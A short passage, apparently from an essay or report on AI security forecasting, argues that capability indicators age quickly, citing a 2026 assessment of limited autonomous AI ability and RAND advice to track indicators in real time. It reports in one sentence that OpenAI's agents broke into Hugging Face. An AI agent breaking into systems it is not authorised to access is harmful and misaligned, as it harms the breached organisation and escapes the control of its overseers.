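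The indicators can also go out of date before planners act on them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues judged that AI models had broad knowledge relevant to security but limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. But that July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The RAND researchers had warned that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advanced quickly, and recommended that planners follow several indicators in real time.
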